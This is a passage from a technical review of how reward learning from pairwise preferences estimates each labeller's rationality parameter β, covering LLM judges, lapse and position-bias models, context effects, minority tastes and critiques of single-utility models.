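Horter and colleagues go further and set β separately for each recorded choice. They give a language model the prompt, both answers and the labeller's choice, and ask how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, they set

β = σ(k(t − D))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. D depends on the chosen answer and not just on the question. In a well-known example, people read about a politically active woman and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A labeller who avoids the error on such a question keeps a high β.

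The formula works for weighting choices but is no longer a model of choice, because the probabilities of the two answers can add up to more than 1. For example, with a utility gap of 1 and a β of 0.98 for picking the correct answer and 0.02 for picking the biased one, the probabilities are 73% and 49%. Also, a low β describes a labeller who picks at random, while a biased labeller may pick the wrong answer quite consistently.

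The tests used questions with known answers from two collections designed to provoke biases. The researchers simulated the labels, by default with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. For a single question with that mix, the correct answer gets the higher utility only if the label favouring it has more than three times the β of the others.

On the larger collection, with 2,900 test questions, a Mistral-7B model trained this way answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and 1.8% after training with β = 1 for every choice. The method scored 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one, and 82.7% with equal numbers. On the smaller collection, it scored 49.2% and the fixed-β versions about 10%, but the test had only 21 questions. A score for truthfulness on unrelated questions barely changed.

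Fixed βs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected, since a common β only rescales the utilities. Training the model directly on the judge's verdicts would have been a more informative comparison. On the larger collection the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time, so most of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge of the right answers. The method improved results by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and by at most 1 point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The method also needs some calibration data. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find where the judge had the direction backwards, and chose k and t using questions with known answers.

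### Language models as labellers

When the labellers are language models, the shortage of overlap largely disappears, because a developer can have every judge compare every pair. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of answers and the reliability of several such judges from their comparisons alone. In its model, BT-σ, the log-odds that judge k prefers one answer to another are the utility gap between them divided by σ_k, so the judge's β is 1/σ_k.

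The judges report probabilities instead of bare choices. If one judge gives answer A an 88% chance of being better and another gives it 73%, those two reports are enough to estimate a rationality ratio of about 2. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and averaging the results removes a preference for whichever answer comes first. The researchers also show that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges amounts to averaging their probabilities, so it has the same faults as a pooled fit to people's choices.

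On three benchmark datasets of generated text, Qian and colleagues report that BT-σ consistently ranked answers better than averaging did. It also beat temperature scaling, which corrects each judge's confidence using human labels. Judges with a low β tended to give circular preferences more often, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. One β per judge was often enough, without separate values for qualities such as coherence.

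When judges report probabilities, β reflects their confidence as well as their accuracy. Suppose every pair has a gap of 1. A judge that always reports 60% for the better answer gets a β of 0.41. Another that always reports 99% for its favourite, but favours the worse answer one time in ten, gets a β of 2.1. The first judge's β is a fifth of the second's, even though the first always favours the better answer. Qian and colleagues consider σ_k meaningful only when there are several judges and they report probabilities. The first condition is right, but the second is unnecessary, because plain choices from several judges also determine the ratios, as they do for people.

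As with people, checking whether judges agree cannot detect an error they all share. Checking each judge for self-contradiction does not detect it either, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the same idea to ranking language models instead of single answers. It separates differences in judges' reliability from differences in preferences, and covers how unequal reliability affects the uncertainty of the ranking.

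### Use in production training

Public information about commercial practice is scarce and old. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its early work, in which the company did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. It banned a small number who provided very poor data and chose the others mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's 2022 work.

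These accounts concern who gets to label, which is separate from how much weight each choice receives. They do not show whether any company now estimates β when it trains a production model. The published experiments mostly use models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* leaves open whether its method works on larger models or when training updates all parameters.

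## When a low rationality estimate means something else

Guessing lowers a labeller's fitted β, but so do habits, biases and unusual values. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* treats a labeller with β = 0 as a spammer who answers at random. The estimate alone does not show that a labeller is answering at random, though the pattern of their errors can often show whether they are.

### Slips on obvious pairs

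Under the Boltzmann rule, a labeller with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time when the utility gap is 1, but only about once in 3,000 choices when the gap is 8. Someone who sometimes presses the wrong button or stops reading will make mistakes however large the gap is.

Crowd-BT, the rival model that scored about as well as the joint Boltzmann fit in earlier tests, describes this second kind of labeller. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each labeller a reliability η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference:

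P(i beats j) = η σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − η) σ(u_j − u_i)

When i is far better than j, the first σ is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the probability is close to η. A labeller with a reliability of 0.8 therefore errs about 20% of the time on even the most obvious pairs. The table compares this labeller with a Boltzmann labeller who errs equally often at a gap of 1.

| Utility gap | Errors, Crowd-BT with η = 0.8 | Errors, Boltzmann with β = 0.57 |
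|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% |
| 8 | 20% | 1% |

The Crowd-BT formula can also be written as (2η − 1)σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − η). When η is above one half, this describes someone who guesses at random with probability 2(1 − η) and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. A reliability of 0.8 corresponds to guessing on 40% of pairs. Psychologists call such guesses lapses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also allowed for lapses in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed that everyone has a 10% chance of answering at random, so the error rate in their model never falls below 5%.

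If a developer fits β to a labeller who lapses, the estimate depends on which pairs that labeller judged. With η = 0.8, the fitted β is 0.57 if all the gaps are 1, 0.33 if they are 4 and 0.17 if they are 8, so the labeller with the easiest pairs looks the least rational. Adding easy test questions to the data would make this worse.

A mistake also affects the estimated utilities differently in the two models. When a labeller picks the worse option at a gap of 4, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is about −0.52 in the Boltzmann model with β = 0.57, but only −0.05 in Crowd-BT with η = 0.8. Under Crowd-BT, the mistake is probably a lapse, so it leaves the utilities almost unchanged.

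Crowd-BT has the opposite weakness. Every labeller who is paying attention has the same β of 1, so the model cannot represent someone who never slips on obvious pairs but struggles with close ones. A formula with both parameters would cover both cases:

P(i beats j) = (1 − λ) σ(β(u_i − u_j)) + λ/2

where λ is the lapse rate. Estimating λ requires easy pairs and estimating β requires harder ones, so each labeller has to judge some of both.

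Chen and colleagues recommend starting every η in Crowd-BT at 1, provided that the labellers are better than chance on average. If there may be too many spammers and malicious labellers for that to hold, they suggest using questions with known answers to set the starting values. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* overstates this by describing Crowd-BT as needing such questions.

### Habits that have nothing to do with the answers

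Some labellers favour the option on the left of the screen, which looks like guessing if the developer randomises the sides. Crowd-BT gives a labeller who always clicks on the left a reliability of about 0.5 and ignores their choices.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose a model called FactorBT that uses the position of each option. Labeller k judges the content with probability σ(γ_k) and otherwise follows a habit:

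P(i beats j) = σ(γ_k) σ(u_i − u_j) + (1 − σ(γ_k)) σ(r_k x)

Here x is 1 if option i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and r_k is the strength of the labeller's preference for the left. With more features, x and r_k become lists and can cover other irrelevant differences, such as the background design of a web page.

Suppose a labeller judges the content 60% of the time and otherwise picks the left-hand option nine times in ten. At a utility gap of 2, they choose the better option 89% of the time when it is on the left and 57% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 73%, exactly what Crowd-BT predicts for a labeller with η = 0.8.

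The developer can learn more from these choices by knowing each option's position. Suppose we know that one option is better by 2, but not which one. In Crowd-BT, any choice by this labeller multiplies the odds that the chosen option is the better one by 2.7. In FactorBT, choosing the right-hand option multiplies those odds by 5.1, because it goes against the labeller's habit, while choosing the left-hand option multiplies them by only 2.1.

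Other models add the bias to the log-odds. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes one from 2024, BARP, in which each labeller adds a fixed bonus to options from a particular group. A large enough utility gap outweighs this bonus. In FactorBT, the bias remains however large the gap is, so the labeller above would never choose a right-hand option more than 64% of the time.

### Plotting errors against the utility gap

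A plot can reveal lapses and habits. The developer estimates the utilities from everyone else's choices, sorts one labeller's pairs by estimated utility gap, and plots the share of choices that went to the worse option. As the gap grows, this share falls towards zero for a Boltzmann labeller with a positive β, but levels off above zero for a labeller who lapses. If the labeller has a position habit, the curve for pairs with the better option on the left will differ from the curve for pairs with it on the right.

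The easiest pairs are the most useful for telling the two labellers apart. In 20 choices at a gap of 8, we would expect 4 errors from the labeller with η = 0.8 and 0.2 from the one with β = 0.57. At a gap of 4, we would expect 4.2 and 1.9, which are too close to distinguish reliably with only 20 choices.

Drawing one curve for all labellers can mislead, though few of them judge enough easy pairs to have their own. In the earlier example with βs of 3 and 0.2, the pooled error rate was 20% at a gap of 2 and still 16% at a gap of 4. The pooled curve seems to level off, although neither labeller ever lapses. It would be safer to combine only labellers whose curves look similar.

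A flat curve at 50% can come from someone who guesses on every pair or from someone who judges carefully by a standard unrelated to the estimated utilities.

### Biases that a lower β can absorb

Some systematic mistakes come from biased judgement rather than physical habit. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with known biases in their grid of coloured tiles, to test whether fitting β would still help when the Boltzmann rule did not hold for the true rewards. Each simulated person followed the rule with β = 1, but applied it to a distorted version of those rewards. As before, the researchers compared the default β of 1 with a fitted β, and they added a third method that modelled the bias exactly.

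| Bias | What the simulated person does | Did fitting β help with demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Gives later rewards less weight | Yes |
| Extremal | Gives extra weight to the most intense moments | Yes |
| Optimism or pessimism | Misjudges the chances of good and bad outcomes | No |

With myopia and the extremal bias together, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with full knowledge of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so fitting β clearly helped, but the results are too imprecise to tell how close it came to full knowledge.

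A small example suggests why a lower β can partly make up for myopia. Suppose a myopic person counts each step half as much as the one before. If one route is better by 1 at each of ten steps, the true gap is 10 but the myopic gap is about 2, and a β of 0.2 describes the choice almost exactly. If a route is instead worse by 1 at the first step and better by 3 at the fifth, the true gap is 2 in its favour but the myopic gap is 0.81 against it. The person then chooses it only 31% of the time, which no positive β applied to the true gap can predict.

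With optimism, by contrast, the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value from calibration did not carry over. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, no reward function fitted the behaviour well at any β. Under severe myopia, nearly all the reward functions fitted equally well, so a good fit was not enough to identify the right one.

These results are mostly about demonstrations, in which people steer a route themselves. For pairwise comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues tested only myopia. Fitting β substantially improved the inferred rewards, though over a narrower range of myopia than for demonstrations. Optimism about what will happen should not matter when a person compares two finished routes.

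The benefit also depends on calibration. If everyone is equally myopic, joint estimation will return high βs and myopic utilities.

### Choices that depend on the other options

In the Boltzmann model, an option's utility does not depend on the other options offered. Psychologists have found many exceptions, known as context effects. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one with a choice of trips. Suppose 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% London, and both trips include free coffee. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee.

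The Boltzmann rule cannot produce this result with fixed utilities and a fixed β above zero, because adding an option can only lower the share of people who choose each existing one. At most 60% now choose Paris, so the log-odds of Paris over London with coffee have fallen from 0.85 to at most 0.41. A developer who trusted the model would conclude that the people had become less than half as rational.

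De Peuter and colleagues explain the effect while keeping utilities stable. In their model, a person has only an imprecise impression of each option's utility but can also tell, with occasional mistakes, which option is better on each attribute. The person combines both kinds of evidence and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, so the person raises their estimate of the value of London with coffee. The exact calculation is too slow for routine use, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. In a second version of the model, the importance of each attribute also depends on the average attributes of the options shown.

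Both versions were tested on four sets of human choices. One set consisted of pairwise choices in which people picked the more compact of two voting districts. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better, the standard model scored 3,432, the first version 3,371 and the second 3,276. An older model with only the shifting weights scored 3,305 and beat both new versions on a set of choices among six cars.

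The gain on pairs may not come from context at all. Take one attribute x, with a weight of w plus a times the average of the two options. The gap is then

(w + a(x_i + x_j)/2)(x_i − x_j) = (w x_i + a x_i²/2) − (w x_j + a x_j²/2)

This is an ordinary utility gap with a curved utility function instead of a straight one. With several attributes, part of the adjustment can be a real context effect, and part is equivalent to curvature. Comparing the new models with a standard model that also allows curvature would show how much context matters for pairs.

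A labeller who sees only two answers cannot be swayed by a third. Context can still affect choices if labellers rank several answers at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, or if they judge a long batch in one sitting. Bugakova and colleagues mention earlier research on labels that depend on the other tasks in the batch.

### When a minority wants something else

The most serious confusion arises when labellers have different utilities. Suppose ten labellers compare pairs of answers that differ by one unit in accuracy and one unit in brevity. The more accurate answer is the briefer one in half the pairs and the longer one in the other half. Eight labellers care only about accuracy and two only about brevity. All ten are equally consistent, and pick the answer they favour 88% of the time.

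The two brevity labellers choose the more accurate answer 88% of the time when it is shorter and 12% of the time when it is longer. Overall they choose it exactly half the time, so if the utilities measure accuracy, their fitted β is zero.

Joint estimation arrives at this result by itself. With unlimited data, it proceeds as follows:

| Stage | Weight on brevity, relative to accuracy | β of accuracy labellers | β of brevity labellers |
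|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 0.11 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| In the limit | 0 | equal and positive | 0 |

If we average the ten people's own weights, brevity should count 0.25 times as much as accuracy. The pooled fit gives brevity somewhat more weight than that, while joint estimation, which fits the βs and then the utilities in each round, gives it none. In this example, the solution that ignores the brevity labellers would remain stable until they made up about two-fifths of the crowd.

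A labeller who cares about both attributes would get a low positive β, and one who wants the less accurate answer, perhaps because they are choosing fiction, would get a negative β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* calls the second labeller "adversarial".

Bugakova and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagree with the majority need not be spammers or malicious, but FactorBT does not give them utilities of their own. It treats their disagreement as part of the randomness in the true answer.

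### Which choices separate taste from noise

Without labeller identifiers, the developer usually cannot tell differences in taste from noise. Suppose an option wins 51.2% of its comparisons with another. Everyone might prefer it by 0.05 in utility, or 70% of people might prefer it by 1 while 30% prefer the alternative by 10. Both cases produce the same win rate, but the average utility gap is 0.05 in the first and −2.3 in the second.

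Two choices from the same person tell more. If a brevity labeller from the example answers the same question twice, forgetting the first answer, the two choices agree 79% of the time. A guesser's agree 50% of the time. (The developer should swap the positions of the answers, since a position habit also produces agreement.)

A developer who already suspects which attribute matters doesn't need to repeat questions. In 20 different pairs, a labeller who prefers brevity picks the briefer answer about 18 times, while one who guesses picks it about 10 times. But a reward model may have thousands of features, and a labeller's 20 choices will seem to follow some of them by chance. As a practical compromise, the developer can look for a few groups of labellers whose choices show the same unexplained pattern.

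The earlier table of log-odds gives a more general test, because labellers who share utilities have proportional rows. Here the accuracy and brevity labellers' rows are not proportional, so fitting the table requires two utility functions.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give a stricter condition. They credit Qin and colleagues with showing that pairwise preferences cannot identify labellers' hidden types and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. This requirement is too strong when each labeller has an identifier and makes many choices, because one person's pairwise choices are enough to determine their utilities up to a zero point and a unit. Rankings help with anonymous data because each one contains several linked choices by the same person.

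### One reward model for people who disagree

If tastes do differ, a developer training one model for everyone has to decide how to combine them. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for averaging people's utilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where each person's zero point lies, which choices can't determine. Equal weights are then the natural choice.

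Shirali and colleagues also show that no method can learn this average from anonymous choices, and ask how much extra information would help. The standard fit goes wrong because the average of σ(gap) across people differs from σ(average gap). To a first approximation, the difference depends on how much the gaps vary between people. Two choices by the same person give information about that variation, so they use such linked choices to approximately correct DPO's training objective.

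An exact correction needs an answer from every type of person on every pair, and it can use only the unanimous answers. The odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the individual gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. (The same method would remove the compression caused by unequal βs. When labellers with β = 3 and β = 0.2 agree, the log-odds of their joint choice are exactly 3.2 times the true gap.) But unanimity is rare. If five types are each evenly split, they all agree one time in 16. Shirali and colleagues prove that no objective of this direct kind can also use the non-unanimous data and still converge to the right answer. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

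*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, October 2025) uses a different method that needs no identifiers. It first shows that, if the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the standard fit averages people's utility weights after multiplying each person's by the average of σ(1 − σ) over that person's choices. This factor is largest for people who are nearly undecided and approaches zero for people with very strong preferences.

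Their remedy changes how the fit scores each choice. The sign estimator picks the utilities that agree with as many choices as possible, regardless of how probable they make each one. For a fixed list of options, this is the criterion Zhang and Chen used to rank them when labellers are unequally reliable. The estimator recovers the order of the average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every person whose utilities differ from the average, another person's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

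The symmetry has to hold for the gaps in utility between options, as it does in their version with weighted features. Their general assumption is too weak because it requires symmetry only for each option separately. Suppose three equal groups give option A utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and give option B utilities of 0, −1 and 1. Both sets of utilities are symmetric around zero, but A wins 53% of the comparisons.

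Aouad and colleagues tested the method on "digital twins", simulated personas calibrated to real people, whose tastes were not forced to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and the average utility weights fell from 63° with the standard fit to 41° with this method, where 90° would mean no relation. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. These gains are useful, although 41° is still a large error. They also prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving it can take eight times as much data.

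The sign estimator cannot help a minority with intense preferences. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with a case much like the earlier one, where tastes are far from symmetric. In it, 70% of people prefer an option by 1 and the rest prefer the alternative by a large amount. If that amount is 10, the option still wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the standard fit does.

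A labeller's consistency can also be interpreted in two ways, and no data can settle which is right because both fit the same log-odds. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone has the same amount of noise, so a very consistent person must care a great deal. Joint estimation assumes that everyone cares equally, so the same person must be very rational. Giving consistent people more weight respects the strength of their preferences under the first interpretation, but under the second it favours better evidence about what everyone wants.

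### When shared utilities are a fair assumption

The assumption of shared utilities is easiest to defend when the question has a factual answer, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the population of a country. Labellers who disagree are still estimating the same quantity, so a labeller whose choices are unrelated to the true value deserves little weight, whatever the reason.

Even then, the majority may be wrong. If the roles in the example were reversed, so that the two minority labellers were specialists who judge accuracy and the other eight went by how fluent an answer sounds, the arithmetic would be the same and the specialists would get a β of zero. To prevent this, the developer needs some calibration questions or an outside reason to trust the specialists.

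The objection to the assumption is much stronger when the answer depends on values. People may want different things from an answer about religion, or differ over how blunt a reply should be. A fitted β then measures how much someone agrees with the prevailing taste. The differences between demographic groups that Liu, Lu and Sun found in PRISM can be read this way. People aged 55 to 64 may have judged more carefully than the baseline group, or the fitted utilities may have been closer to their tastes. A developer who gave less weight to groups with low βs would be discounting their preferences because they were unusual.

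Many real questions mix matters of fact, such as the dose in an answer about medication, with matters of taste, such as the answer's tone. One option is to ask labellers about accuracy and tone separately, and to estimate β only from their accuracy judgements. Those estimates could also show whether a labeller with unusual tastes is otherwise careful.

### Choices that do not express a utility

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole approach, including models that give every labeller a separate utility function, because people often have several values with no fixed rate of exchange between them. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

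On such a pair, a labeller might choose each option half the time. The Boltzmann model would treat that as a tie, or as a sign of low β if other people's choices implied that one option was better. Adding a slightly better version of A can distinguish the cases. Suppose a labeller picks A over B 50% of the time, and the better version over A 95% of the time. If A and B are tied, the labeller should also pick the better version over B 95% of the time. If the labeller picks it over B only 55% of the time, no single utility scale fits the choices. Fitting one anyway would lower the estimate of β, although the labeller has made no mistake.

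Another objection is that people construct preferences when asked for them, using reasons and concepts such as helpfulness or honesty. A choice shows only the result. Two labellers may choose the same answer for different reasons, and a model trained on their choices may generalise in a way that one of them would reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose separately modelling how people evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against one another where they can, and then decide. They also suggest replacing the single utility with a list of utilities, one for each value, or with a range.

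More flexible models make it harder to infer anything from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, without limits on what a utility function can be, any sequence of actions is consistent with a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the possibility that people systematically choose what they want least. This generalizes the sign ambiguity of β. To address the problem, they assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, which restricts the possible errors more than a general bias model would and gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer.

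A single utility scale can still be useful despite this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Judging which of two passages is harder to read probably qualifies. Choosing the better of two answers to an open question about how to live may not, and a low β there could mean that the labeller found no single scale for comparing the answers.
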